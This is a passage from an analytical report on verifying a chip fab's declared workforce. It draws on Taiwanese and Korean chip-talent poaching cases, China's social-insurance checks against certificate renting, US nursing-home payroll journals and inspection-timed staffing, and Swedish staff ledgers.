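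Comparing records would have been more useful where engineers worked for the company through an agency. According to *Taiwan Probes Chinese Firms for Poaching Chip Talent*, the bureau said that some Chinese firms had dispatched staff through local hiring agencies. The insurance register would then presumably show the agency as the employer, while a list of people entering the company's office would include the same engineers. Agency work is common and legal, so such a mismatch would only be a reason to ask who the agency's client was.

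Large moves of staff also show up in the previous employer's records. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Chinese state-owned company Tongfang allegedly disguised its funding by setting up a Taiwanese firm, which poached a research team of nearly 100 people. If most of that team came from one company, its staff lists from before and after would differ by dozens of names, and the insurance register would show most of those people arriving at the same new firm within a few months. An inspector could look for the same pattern by comparing two successive declarations from a fab, and then visit the new employer.

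That visit might reveal more than it would have in Taiwan, where the suspected firms were real workplaces and a headcount would have found people. A company that existed only to employ the staff of a hidden fab would have to explain why 300 insured engineers were never in its offices.

### South Korea: memory engineers and a fertiliser company

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is a Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Soon after it was founded in 2016, it recruited engineers from Samsung to work in Hefei. *"100% Samsung's"* (Chae, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree that draws on the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, reports that some of the Koreans joined in the name of a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) describes a fertiliser cover story for only one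 suspect, a former Samsung executive who became CXMT's head of development. He allegedly pretended to work at a fertiliser plant to get round Samsung's non-compete clause and avoid the attention of South Korea's intelligence service.

So the number of people with a false employer may be one or several. The wider case involves more people. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reports an allegation that a former Samsung manager named Kim and his associates recruited 20 engineers from Samsung and its affiliates. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul announced charges against ten people, five of them in detention, over the transfer of Samsung's DRAM process to CXMT, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking 'K-Semiconductor' Technology*. CXMT declined to comment when Heekyong Yang of Reuters asked about the indictments.

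According to Chae, the case began in 2022 during an investigation into a separate leak of Korean chip-making equipment technology. That leak involved Kim, who had run the first phase of CXMT's development. Investigators seized a server and found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's process recipe, the step-by-step plan for making its DRAM. DIGITIMES gives a slightly different account, in which the intelligence service uncovered Kim's involvement in May 2023 and urged prosecutors to investigate. Prosecutors later used handwriting analysis to identify the researcher who had copied out the recipe. He is still in China and is the subject of an Interpol red notice.

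The verdicts reported so far concern the stolen technology, not who employed the engineers on paper. In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former Samsung employee named Jeon to seven years in prison for conspiring in the leak. Jeon had denied the charges throughout his trial but admitted wrongdoing on appeal in September. Profit's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reports that CXMT did not immediately respond to a request for comment. An appeal court gave Kim six years and a fine, but the Supreme Court sent his case back in February 2026 because the judges had not ruled separately on his acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. Most of the other defendants deny knowing that anyone had taken the recipe illegally and argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and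 memory.

Of these cases, the checks would have been most likely to catch the fertiliser company, provided inspectors were in the right building. The company's payroll and insurance entries might well have matched. A headcount there would have found no memory engineers among the fertiliser workers, but an inspector of chip fabs would have had no reason to visit.

In CXMT's fab, however, the Koreans would have been easy to find. If a declaration had left them out, inspectors identifying people at random inside the building would soon have met some of these unlisted workers. If it had listed them under their employer on paper, the inspectors would have wanted to know why a fertiliser company had staff in a cleanroom. The cover was meant to deceive Samsung and the authorities in Seoul. Colleagues in Hefei presumably knew who the Koreans worked for, and DIGITIMES reports that three other former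 Samsung employees, whom prosecutors indicted in October 2025, held posts at CXMT itself, one as head of the second phase of development.

### What brought the cases to light

People who talked to a reporter revealed the Shenzhen aliases. Surveillance preceded the summons in the Taiwanese data-analysis case, and the CXMT case began with a server seized for another inquiry. Press accounts do not credit insurance records, bank transfers or travel records with starting any of the three cases, although the Korean court did find that CXMT had paid Jeon 2.9 billion won, just under $2 million, over six years, according to PC Gamer's *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment*.

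This is weaker evidence against record checks than it looks. Investigators seldom publish what first made them suspicious, and the Taiwanese bureau may have used insurance or tax data to choose its targets without mentioning it. The known cases also include only false employers that were detected, since the others led to no prosecution or article.

The timing is more worrying for an agreement on chips. CXMT began recruiting from Samsung in 2016, six years before investigators found the photographs, and was mass-producing that DRAM by 2023. An inspectorate that relied on informants and lucky searches could easily learn of a hidden fab's staff only when the fab was almost ready to run.

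The South Koreans also had no power to search a payroll or count staff in Hefei, though their own registers could probably show that an engineer had stopped working for Samsung. The Chinese authorities can check payrolls and headcounts there, and they already use social-insurance data to look for people registered at one firm and working at another.

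## China's use of social-insurance records to find people registered at one firm and working at another

Chinese building firms must have enough licensed professionals on staff to hold a business licence, and some meet the requirement with people who work elsewhere. In this practice, called guazheng (roughly "hanging a certificate"), an engineer collects a fee for letting a firm register his certificate as if he worked there. The firm's staff list then names a real, qualified person who is never there, much as a declared fab's list could name a worker who has been diverted elsewhere. Since 2018 the authorities have searched for such people nationwide, mainly by checking who pays their social insurance.

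Southern Weekend, a Guangzhou newspaper, looked into the same practice among engineers who write environmental impact assessments. ChinaFile republished the article in English as *China's EIA Industry Rife with Fraud*. Rules dating from 2005 required an assessment firm with the top class of licence to employ ten qualified engineers. According to a whistle-blower, a full-time engineer cost well over 100,000 yuan a year, but a firm could register an absent one for 40,000 to 50,000. Li Zhiqing, an environmental economist at Fudan University, described the same incentive years later in Caixin Global's *Perverse Incentives Plague Environmental Impact Reporting in China* (2021).

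### Comparing the certificate with the insurance payer

China's housing ministry (2018) and six other national agencies, including those for labour, transport and railways, began the construction campaign with a joint notice on 22 November 2018. It covered architects, design engineers, cost engineers, supervising engineers and constructors (who are licensed to run building projects). The notice defines guazheng as being registered at one firm while actually working at another. The agencies told provincial officials to look above all for people whose social insurance was through a firm other than the one on their certificate, and to investigate each case.

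The insurance payer therefore stands in for the workplace, and it can be misleading in both directions. These are the possible results for an engineer whose certificate is registered at firm A:

| Who pays the insurance | Where the engineer works | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Passes, correctly |
| B | B | Flagged, correctly: the usual form of guazheng |
| B | A | Flagged, but a false alarm |
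| A | B | Passes, although A's staff list is false |

The comparison catches the usual form because firm B actually employs the engineer and insures him, while firm A saves money by not insuring him. A diverted worker belongs in the bottom row because the declared fab still insures him.

People and firms had until the end of January 2019 to cancel false registrations, and officials could choose not to punish those who did. Officials then had until the end of June to compare registrations with social-insurance records. Anyone they caught would lose the registration and could not apply again for three years. Both the person and the firm would go on a public blacklist. Employment agencies that brokered certificates risked losing their licences.

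If a firm had many suspect registrations, the agencies also required local officials to check whether the managers named for its building projects were actually at their posts. Chongqing's housing commission (2019) broadened the order when passing it on, telling its districts to check the managers and technical staff of projects generally.

### Six kinds of honest mismatch

Ten weeks after the first notice, the housing ministry (2019) issued a supplement to deal with problems that had come up. It extended the amnesty to 31 March and the deadline for the comparison to the end of August. It also listed six groups who would not normally count as guazheng, provided they really worked where they were registered:

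- retired people, including those who had lawfully retired early;
- staff who had kept their public-sector status after a restructuring, and worked for a subsidiary of the public institution that insured them;
- university teachers and researchers working for their university's own design, supervision or costing firm;
- former military personnel who had chosen to find their own jobs;
- people whose insurance had been bought out when a company restructured or the state took their land;
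- anyone else with a basis in law or national policy.

A chip fab could have people in several of these groups. The Shenzhen laboratory recruited retired engineers, and a fab might borrow researchers from a university or staff from a parent company. Inspectors would need to decide how to treat such people before matching records, because even Chinese authorities do not treat them all alike. The Shanghai housing commission's *Bulletin on Unannounced Site Safety Inspections in June 2024* describes a main contractor's safety officer who was doing the job on the right building site but was employed by the contractor's subsidiary. Officials recorded this as a problem because the subsidiary was a separate company.

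Everyone outside the six groups had to make the two records agree. Anyone who could not do so in time had to explain why in writing and got at most one extra month. After that, officials would treat the mismatch as guazheng. Officials therefore did not have to establish where thousands of people actually worked, but the burden of proof fell on the engineers.

Some engineers could not easily fix the mismatch because a former employer would not help cancel their registration. The ministry let provinces cancel it at one side's request, with proof that the job had ended. Without that proof, a province could publicly mark the registration as abnormal. A firm that used the person in a bid then had to bring them to the bidding, and if the person was already running a project, local officials had to check on site. A fab inspectorate could similarly put anyone with an unexplained mismatch at the top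 of its list for in-person checks, without treating the mismatch as proof of cheating.

Guangdong's housing department (2019) divided the work between the province and its cities. The province received and distributed the national registration data, and each city checked its own mismatches and listed the exempt people by category.

### A third of a random sample

In November 2022, almost four years after the first notice, Sichuan's housing department listed 4,177 constructors whose insurance payer did not match their registered firm. In April 2023 it published a random check in which 1,200 of 3,402 constructors, or 35 percent, had the same mismatch. Both figures come from a Workers' Daily investigation that appeared in the Xinyang Evening News as *No Exam, Certificate Rented Out* (2023). The article credits linking government databases with good results against guazheng. Linking them may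 well have made guazheng easier to find, but a 35 percent mismatch rate after years of threatened three-year bans does not suggest that it deterred many people.

The department called these people suspects, though some of them probably had an honest explanation. It marks a suspect's registration as abnormal, publishes the name and revokes the certificate if nobody objects. Some of those who don't object may be innocent people who didn't see the notice.

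At the Sichuan rate, the example fab of 2,000 people would produce about 700 flags, and at half a day each, one inspector would need about 350 working days to check them. A real fab should produce far fewer, because it has no business reason to rent certificates. But a chipmaker that insures its staff through several related companies could produce close to 700 without hiding anybody.

### How firms adapted

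The housing and labour ministries ordered another national round in 2024. Fujian's housing department, in its *Work Plan Against Illegal Guazheng* (2024), gave firms until the end of October to correct their registrations and scheduled checks from November to February. Officials would now also compare the registered firm with the employer paying into the housing provident fund, a savings scheme for buying or renting a home. A firm that wanted a rented engineer to pass both comparisons would have to pay into both social insurance and the housing fund. According to the housing ministry's *National Housing Provident Fund 2024 Annual Report* (2025), 5.29 million employers paid into the fund for 176 million people in 2024.

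Some firms had apparently started paying contributions for people who did not work for them, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. The Fujian plan states that pension contributions made for a person as an employee of the certificate-renting firm will not count towards the years needed for a pension, and that the scheme will refund the person's own account. That rule would be pointless if no firms were making such contributions. It also gives an engineer a reason to refuse to rent out his certificate, because he could lose years of credit towards his pension.

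Firms can also move a person's insurance shortly before a check. In its 2025 campaign, the Huzhou city government (2025) gave priority to checking projects where key staff had joined the winning firm's insurance within three months of the bidding deadline. It also looked for attendance records that clearly contradicted the site diary or the supervising engineer's log. Inspectors at a fab could likewise ask for several years of contribution history instead of one month's, and look closely at anyone who joined shortly before the state made its declaration. They could also compare the gate log with maintenance reports and shift handover notes, which name the people who did the work.

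Since August 2024, Fujian's housing department (2024) has also excluded anyone employed or registered at two firms when counting the staff a firm needs for its licence.

The checks can still miss individual cases for a long time. In July 2025 Fujian's housing department (2025) revoked the registration of a constructor who had hidden a job held elsewhere since May 2023. The constructor had renewed the registration in February 2024, nine months into that job. A few months before the revocation, in *Revocation Decision No. 17* (2025), the housing ministry acted against an engineer who had worked for a company in Anhui while registered at a design institute in Guangdong.

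Registering with a distant firm helps people avoid discovery. Another whistle-blower told Southern Weekend that assessment firms wanted their rented engineers close by, so they could call them in for an inspection, while the engineers preferred to register far away. Of the apparent false registrations the newspaper found among Beijing's engineers, 71 percent were with companies outside Beijing, in 24 provinces.

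When three officials came to audit an assessment firm in Shenzhen, the firm called its engineers in, so a headcount that day would have found everyone present. But the officials questioned the engineers one by one, and they could not answer questions about their projects. Some could not name the street the office was on, and their computers did not work. These engineers had hardly ever been to the office. An engineer diverted from a declared chip factory may have worked there for ten years before leaving, so he would know the street and most of his colleagues. Inspectors would have to ask him what he did on a particular recent day and check his answer against the machine logs.

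Southern Weekend also searched online for registered assessment engineers who shared a name with an employee of another environmental body. It found 834 suspects, about 16 percent of the 5,349 engineers whom the environment ministry's data centre listed in the provinces covered. Some of these matches will be coincidences, because many Chinese people share a full name. The newspaper cited in support an official list of 62 false registrations, 55 of which involved public employees. But the list is limited evidence, because the ministry's audits were linked to complaints from an environmental group that had looked only for public employees. Foreign inspectors who already had the staff declaration could still run this kind of search before they arrive.

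### What an insurance entry records

A Chinese employer registers its staff with the local social-insurance office and pays contributions there, so each entry links a person to a company and a city. In Zhengzhou, the labour authorities deal with employers who fail to register workers or pay too little, the insurance office draws up the collection plan, and the tax office collects the money, according to the city labour bureau's *Notice on Social-Insurance Enforcement* (2019). The housing fund has its own 341 management centres nationwide. Inspectors can compare the records these offices hold, which means a forger has more records to alter.

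An entry may name a company other than the one where the person works. Under Chinese labour law, an agency that dispatches workers to a client is their employer and has to insure them. The rules limit dispatched workers to 10 percent of a client's workforce. A fab with a workforce of 2,000 could therefore lawfully have 200 people registered under an agency's name, as many as the larger scheme in the worked example diverts. Staff of outside contractors would add to that number.

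Some companies also pay an agency to insure their own employees in a city where the company has no office. The entry then names a firm that neither employs nor supervises the person. In both cases inspectors would need the agency's client list and monthly invoices to connect the worker to the fab.

Employers also have a reason to leave workers out of the records. Contributions rise with wages up to a ceiling, so a firm saves money by reporting a lower wage or not registering a worker. Some workers agree because their take-home pay goes up. A Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since September 2025 invalidates agreements to skip contributions. A worker who accepted one can still resign over the unpaid contributions and claim compensation.

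Under-reported wages hardly matter for a staff check, because the worker's name is still in the register. Leaving workers out is more serious, because a real employee who is missing from the register looks the same as an uninsured ghost employee. Large chipmakers probably leave out few of their engineers, who are hard to replace and can complain, but the cleaning and catering firms on the same site may leave out more of their workers.

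Chinese companies also submit a yearly filing to the market regulator stating how many people they insure, and the regulator publishes the number online. Anyone abroad can read it, but it is hard to compare with a listed chipmaker's annual report, because the filing covers one legal company and the annual report covers the whole group. SMIC's fabs in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and Tianjin belong to several subsidiaries. An analyst would have to add up the subsidiaries' figures and allow for foreign offices and staff whom someone else insures, and even then a gap of a few hundred people would mean very little.

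The published figures are more useful for tracking change. If a fab's operating company reported 300 fewer insured employees while production stayed the same, that would be worth asking about, as would a new company that insures 300 people and has no obvious business. But companies fill in these figures themselves.

### When the state is the party being inspected

In the certificate campaign, the national government wanted to find false registrations and could order every province to search for them. Even so, Chinese authorities did not always ask for independent evidence. In late 2018, during a separate review of building firms, Guangdong's housing department (2018) told firms that they did not need to submit proof of their staff's insurance. Instead, a firm's legal representative could sign a promise that the insurance was genuine. In a fab inspection, the equivalent promise would come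 from the state, and inspectors would learn almost nothing from it.

Public bodies in China have also filed false job records when their superiors judged them by the results. Sixth Tone's *China Steps Up Crackdown on Fake Employment* (2023) quotes students who said universities were pressing them to sign bogus employment contracts to meet job quotas, and sometimes submitted agreements without their knowledge. The South China Morning Post's *China's bleak employment data could be worse* reports that the education ministry had banned this and sent out inspection teams. A false insurance entry is more expensive than a false contract because somebody has to pay the contributions every month. But a government building a secret fab could easily afford them, and it would have no ministry above it to send inspectors.

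It may not need to forge anything, though, if it leaves a diverted worker's registration unchanged. Tax or housing-fund records would then list the same employer as the register, so comparing them would not reveal the diversion.

Gate logs could fill that gap if they were complete. Zhengzhou's building sites were supposed to register every worker by name and record attendance by card. In August 2019 the city construction bureau's *Report on Real-Name Labour Management* (2019) gave Erqi district 100 percent for entering project information but only 41 percent for card attendance, and Xingyang 86 and 34 percent. A chip fab controls its doors much more tightly than a building site does, so its log should be more complete, but the operator still keeps that log.

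Medical insurance claims provide some evidence of where people are, which contribution records do not. Chinese medical insurance can settle hospital bills from other provinces, and the claim shows where the patient was treated. If dozens of engineers at a declared fab, or their children, regularly saw doctors in the same city 500 kilometres away, inspectors would have good reason to ask about that city. They could request totals by hospital district, so that individual medical histories stayed in the insurance office. A state could defeat this test by opening a clinic at a hidden site and keeping its bills out of the insurance system.

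## United States nursing homes: payroll records replace self-reported staffing

American nursing homes must report to the government the paid hours of every nurse and aide for every day of the year. This is more detailed than the certificates and insurance records that Chinese officials compared to see which firm employed an engineer. About 15,500 homes file these daily records, and researchers have compared them with what the same homes used to report about themselves. A nursing home gains by showing more people at work than it has, as does a state that wants to hide that it has diverted workers from a fab.

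The homes report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicare, which insures older people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. State inspectors visit each home for CMS about once a year. CMS also publishes a rating of one to five stars for every home, based partly on staffing, and families use it to choose a home.

### From a two-week form to daily hours

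Before April 2018, the staffing rating used figures that homes supplied for the two weeks before an inspection. Nobody verified them, and KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* reports that homes sometimes anticipated inspections and could add staff beforehand. Congress required payroll-based records instead in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and CMS began collecting them in 2016 under the name Payroll-Based Journal.

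A home lists each worker under an identifier that stays the same, with job type, daily hours and status as employee or contractor. Homes must file these records at least once a quarter. The Payroll-Based Journal covered an average of 3.6 million staff a year between 2017 and mid-2021, according to *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks*.

The federal rule, reproduced in CMS's *PBJ Policy Manual* (2018), covers agency and contract staff as well as employees. Under *Tag F851*, the guidance for inspectors, the home must be able to trace its entries to payroll, an invoice or a contract. The same rule would suit a fab's agency operators. The journal leaves out housekeepers and others who mainly look after the building. A fab agreement should not copy that exemption, because a state could then hide an engineer by listing them as a cleaner.

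An auditor working for CMS checks some homes against these documents. Records of the same shift can differ even when nobody has falsified them, so the rules have to specify which record counts. For instance, a home may deduct a full meal break from a shift when the time clock shows a shorter one, and CMS's *PBJ Policy Manual FAQ* (2018) says auditors will not penalise homes for the difference.

Chen and Dillender (2025) report in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that a nursing home that submits false information receives the lowest staffing rating, one star. That can lower the home's overall rating and lead it to lose patients. In 2018 CMS also said it would lower the ratings of homes that had gone seven or more days without a registered nurse, the most highly trained type of nurse in the journal.

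### How far the self-reports were off

KFF Health News compared the first payroll figures with the old reports from more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12 percent.

Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski published a fuller study in *Health Affairs* in July 2019. They compared payroll data for 15,399 homes from April 2017 to March 2018 with the homes' own reports and inspection dates. They too found that 70 percent of homes had reported more staff than their payroll data showed, according to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* in McKnight's. The difference was largest at for-profit homes. HealthDay (2019) reports that average hours per resident were lower in the payroll data than in the homes' own reports for every type of nursing staff and every type of owner.

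The 12 percent gap may reflect differences in measurement as well as false reporting. CMS warned against expecting the two sets of figures to match, because they covered different periods and counted hours differently. A senior official at the industry's trade group likened the comparison to setting Fahrenheit against Celsius. Grabowski thought it was fair, since Medicare used both sets to rate homes. He is right about the ratings, but that does not show how much of the gap was dishonest.

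If the old forms counted a full eight-hour shift and the payroll journal deducts half an hour for a meal, that alone would lower the staffing figure by 6 percent. Extra staffing around inspections could account for up to about 5 percent more, judging by later data. So definitions and timing might explain most of the gap, even if no home filed a false form. They explain less well why the gap was widest at for-profit homes, although those homes also add more staff when inspectors come.

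The clearest advantage of payroll data over the old forms is that it covers the whole year. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that staffing was about 17 percent lower at weekends than on weekdays, and 38 percent lower for registered nurses. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes reported at least one day with no registered nurse at work, although federal rules require one for eight hours every day. Homes had no reason to invent these absences, so the payroll data is more believable than a form on which they could write in a nurse who wasn't there.

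CMS also calculates how much staff each home should have, based on how ill its residents are. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), 54 percent of homes reached that level on fewer than one day in five.

Stan Hugo, a retired maths teacher whose wife lived at the Beechtree home in Ithaca, New York, counted the aides he saw on each visit and photographed the staffing log in the lobby for comparison. One Sunday he found two aides for the 40 residents on his wife's floor. This was close to Beechtree's payroll records, which show one aide for every 18 residents on its worst days. Yet the home had four stars out of five for staffing, and its payroll figures were similar to its earlier self-reported ones. Its average was accurate, but families could not use it to tell how many aides worked on Sundays.

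### Extra staff while inspectors are in the building

Because the journal has an entry for every day, researchers can also see how a home behaves when it is under inspection. Geng and her co-authors found that staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked in the inspection week and then fell. Chen and Dillender measured the effect more closely with data from 2017 to 2019 on more than 15,000 homes. They compared each day with the same home's usual level for that year, month and day of the week. Total staff hours peaked on the day before the inspection ended, while temporary discharges peaked earlier:

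| Measure | Change on its own peak day |
|---|---|
| Nurses' hours | up 10.2 hours, or 8.0% |
| Nursing assistants' hours | up 6.6 hours, or 3.4% |
| All staff hours | up 23.6 hours, or 5.9% |
| New admissions | down 9% |
| Temporary discharges | up 4% |

Staff hours returned to normal, or slightly below it, the day after inspectors left. The extra nursing hours came almost entirely from the homes' own employees, who seem to have worked more shifts. Homes also improved the ratio of staff to patients by taking in fewer people and sending some residents to hospital for a few days, as the last two rows of the table show. If inspectors judged a fab's staffing by the number of machines running, the fab could similarly mislead them by switching some machines off.

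Inspections are supposed to be unannounced, so it matters whether the extra staff arrived before or after the inspectors. Chen and Dillender could not tell, because the public data have reliable end dates for inspections but not start dates. For *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (2026), Gandhi, Olenski and Shi obtained start dates through freedom-of-information requests. They found that staffing jumped markedly on the day an inspection began and stayed high for about four days, while the average inspection takes five. They think homes call people in to help the inspectors look round, and mostly do not get tip-offs about exact dates.

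That explanation is innocent, but it still poses a problem for headcounts, because it means a home with no warning can fill out its shifts on the first day. At the example fab of 2,000 people, a rise of 5.9 percent would add between 50 and 60 people to the Tuesday morning count. That would more than cover the 20-person gap left by the smaller scheme and fill about half of the 101-person gap left by the larger one. A state hiding something would presumably try harder than a nursing home. Inspectors would therefore need to finish counting before managers could bring anyone in, and daily totals cannot show how quickly the nursing homes brought in extra staff.

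Grabowski did not want to punish homes for adding staff during an inspection, but he thought inspectors should know whether the staffing they saw was typical. At a fab, inspectors could compare the day's gate log with logs from the weeks before and after. An average nursing home adds only about three eight-hour shifts during an inspection, and nobody could distinguish that from an ordinary busy day without averaging over thousands of homes. Sixty extra people at one fab would be much easier to spot, provided the operator had not altered the log.

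Inspectors saw most homes at their best but could still rank them, at least roughly. Chen and Dillender estimated that staying at a home with an above-median inspection rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. They based the estimate on how far patients lived from highly rated and poorly rated homes, so that differences in who chose which home would not bias it. A rough ranking of sites would not help at a fab, where the question is whether a particular number of people really work there.

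### Visits that come round once a year

Inspectors must return to each nursing home within 15 months, and a state's average gap between inspections can't exceed 12 months. The visits are unannounced but easy to anticipate, since 74 percent take place 40 to 60 weeks after the last one. To study what homes did between inspections, Gandhi and colleagues combined staffing hours and measures of care, such as the use of antipsychotic drugs to restrain residents, into a single index of effort.

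Effort stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might still return to check on corrections. It then fell to a low, flat level and rose again after about week 35, as the next inspection became likely. Homes in states with shorter gaps between inspections increased their effort sooner, which is good evidence that they were responding to the schedule. Patients' survival followed the same pattern.

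The researchers then used a model to estimate the effect of making inspection times random while keeping the number of inspections the same. The threat of inspection already saves an estimated 886 lives a year, and random timing would save 10 percent more, the same gain as from 10 percent more inspections. Regulators' information would be slightly less up to date, because some homes would wait a long time for a visit. Inspections at fixed intervals would save 12.9 percent fewer lives than the present system.

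These percentages come from nursing care and will not carry over to fabs, but a predictable inspection schedule would have the same weakness. If inspectors came roughly once a year, a state could leave its diverted engineers at the hidden fab for eight months and recall them when a visit became likely. If every week instead had the same 1 in 52 chance of a visit, inspectors would still average one visit a year, but the chance of a visit during those eight months (about 35 weeks) would be about 49 percent.

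Payroll data can also help inspectors choose which days to visit. CMS became concerned about homes that reported days without a registered nurse, and Bricker Graydon's *CMS directive orders state agencies to increase weekend surveys* describes the agency's order for more weekend inspections. Inspectors could use a fab's shift records to choose nights when the declared crew looked small.

### What payroll hours leave out

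Geng and her co-authors acknowledged that payroll data might not separate hours worked from paid leave and might miss some of salaried staff's hours, though four in five nursing home employees are paid hourly. CMS has since clarified that nursing hours in the Payroll-Based Journal must be hours worked on site, according to *CMS updates PBJ materials*, a notice from LeadingAge, an association of care providers. Whether a home complies with that rule depends on its own timekeeping.

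For *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026), auditors at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General sampled 100 items from the registered nurses' hours for March 2024 and asked for the supporting documents. The hours in 45 items were not properly supported. The auditors estimated that such errors affected about 53,000 nurses nationally (42 percent) and 938,000 hours (5 percent).

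That is about 18 hours per affected nurse, or roughly two shifts in the month, which looks more like poor bookkeeping than invented nurses. LeadingAge (2026) lists errors such as counting meal breaks, training, hours nobody worked, and work by nurses without a proper licence. Some homes also left out hours that nurses had worked. One category of error, off-site hours, resembles the problem of the diverted worker.

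The homes produced no documents at all for two further items, totaling 336 hours, which makes these items more relevant to anyone looking for ghost employees. If each item was one nurse's month, as the national estimate suggests, the average was 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour days, the same as the number of weekdays in March 2024. The items could represent two full-time nurses whose paperwork had gone missing or two who never existed. Two cases in 100 are too few to estimate the rate of either reliably.

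At the example fab, an error rate of 42 percent would leave inspectors with 840 names to explain if they flagged everyone with any unsupported hours. But a diverted worker is missing for months, so they could ignore discrepancies of a day or two and look only at people with whole weeks unsupported. The Texas inspector general had a more basic problem at one home, Westchase Health and Rehabilitation Center, where inspectors could not verify the home's reports. Texas OIG's *OIG inspectors discover errors in reported nursing home staff hours* reports that 85 percent of 964 payroll records were accurate, but managers recorded hours in several ways, and every method produced errors when inspectors tested it.

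CMS has been slow to tighten its checks. Its journal auditor does not have to verify that a home has corrected the errors found in an earlier audit. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended changing that, along with three other measures, and its records list all four as not yet implemented. CMS agreed with two and rejected one. A year earlier, PALTmed's *OIG report finds CMS staffing data use falls short* (2025) reported that CMS was alerting state inspectors only to homes with no registered-nurse hours at all, so a home that reported two hours a day instead of the required eight would not appear on the list.

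*Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* explains that federal rules still set no general ratio of staff to residents. Some states have their own minimums. Homes still file their hours, and in the first quarter of 2026 they reported an average of 3.75 nursing hours per resident per day, according to LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for residents.

### Where the comparison with a fab breaks down

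CMS has leverage over nursing homes that no inspectorate would have over a state. Medicare and Medicaid are the main payers for three quarters of residents, and a home that provides severely substandard care can lose that income. A state hiding its own fab would not worry about a one-star rating. Only 6 percent of homes are government-owned. The rest are private businesses, and the government auditing them has no reason to help them deceive it.

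The number of homes also makes the American evidence stronger than anything fab inspectors could collect. Errors that reveal little about one home form a clear pattern across 15,000, and researchers can compare many homes to learn what is normal. In a country with two or three advanced fabs, inspectors would have to learn each fab's normal staffing from its own history, which might include the diversion from the first day.

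The American auditors also did not face a deception designed to survive a payroll check. They tested whether documents supported the hours in the journal. A chip factory engineer diverted to other work would pass that test if his manager had signed his timesheets.

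## Sweden and Belgium: registers of who is on site today

The American auditors looked at nursing hours long after the shifts were over. In Sweden, tax inspectors can visit a restaurant unannounced and compare the people in the kitchen with a list that the owner has to update at the start and end of every shift. Belgium has a daily register for larger building sites, and the entries go into a government database. Both countries mainly want to catch undeclared work and similar fraud, so their inspectors look for workers who are missing from the list. Fab inspectors would look for such workers too, but would worry more about absent engineers whom the factory had listed as present.

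### The Swedish staff ledger

Swedish restaurants and hairdressers have had to keep a staff ledger (personalliggare) since 2007. The duty now extends to garages, food and tobacco wholesalers, beauty salons and laundries. Many building sites have had to keep an electronic one since January 2016, according to the Swedish Tax Agency's *Are you ordering or carrying out construction activities?*

The Swedish Government's draft law *Effektivare kontrollmöjligheter i systemen för rot, rut, grön teknik och personalliggare* (2026) sets out the current rules beside proposed changes. A firm must record everyone who works there, including people it does not employ or pay, and enter each person's start and finish times as they happen. It must keep the entries for at least two years.

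A bill with the same title, which the Swedish Government put to parliament in June 2026, explains what inspectors can do on a visit. They compare the people at work with the ledger and may ask anyone to prove their identity. On a building site they may also ask which firm the person is working for. If the ledger is missing or wrong, the firm pays 12,500 kronor, plus 2,500 for each person at work without an entry. A restaurant with three unlisted workers would pay 20,000 kronor. The basic fine doubles if the firm offends again within a year.

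Inspectors can do little beyond that. They may check that the firm has kept its old entries, but not whether those entries are correct. They generally can't ask why a name is missing unless they first order a limited audit of the firm's staff records. With these powers, fab inspectors could find an unlisted worker in the cleanroom but could not look up how often a particular engineer had come in since March.

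The bill would change this from 1 January 2027. Inspectors could ask about employment and compare past ledger entries with the pay that firms report to the tax agency for each person. Someone in the ledger without reported pay may be working off the books. The comparison would also find people with reported pay but no ledger entries. The government suggests that in such cases an employer might be reporting false pay so that somebody can show an income. At a fab, a diverted worker would produce the same mismatch, unless the fab also made false ledger entries for him.

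### Whether the ledgers work

Visits became much rarer after the first year. Svenskt Näringsliv (2017), a business federation, reports that inspectors made 31,000 ledger visits in 2007 and about 5,800 in 2014. The tax agency said the number fell because it now chose firms by risk.

*En utvärdering av personalliggarsystemet* (2019), by the Swedish parliament's tax committee, evaluated Sweden's staff register system through interviews and a survey of tax officials. Just under 30 percent of the officials estimated that they found discrepancies on more than half of their visits to restaurants and other cash businesses. Just over 20 percent gave the same estimate for building sites. These are officials' impressions of visits that were partly aimed at risky firms, so they do not show what share of all firms have unlisted workers.

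Norway, which has similar lists for some trades, has a firmer figure. Officials checked nearly 2,000 businesses in 2019 and found errors in the staff lists of 18 percent, according to the accounting journal Revisjon og Regnskap (2020). But these errors can include missing finishing times, not only missing people.

It is harder to tell whether ledgers reduce undeclared work. A Swedish official inquiry credited them with an effect in restaurants, but Svenskt Näringsliv argued that the inquiry's evaluation did not show this. If declared wages in restaurants rose after 2007, that could be because owners feared an inspection or because the economy was growing, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two. A better test would compare restaurants with a trade that did not yet have to keep ledgers, such as garages before 2018. If declared wages rose faster in restaurants, the ledger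 would be a more likely cause, provided nothing else had changed for only one of the trades.

The committee also found that few visits led to a deeper investigation, though a high share of those investigations ended in a changed tax bill. Building firms were especially hard to investigate because their employees work at several sites in the same period. A chipmaker that moves engineers between three plants would be hard to investigate for the same reason. Many firms thought the system was too easy to fool, and the committee acknowledged that a dishonest firm can have a flawless ledger.

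### Belgium links the person, the firm and the site

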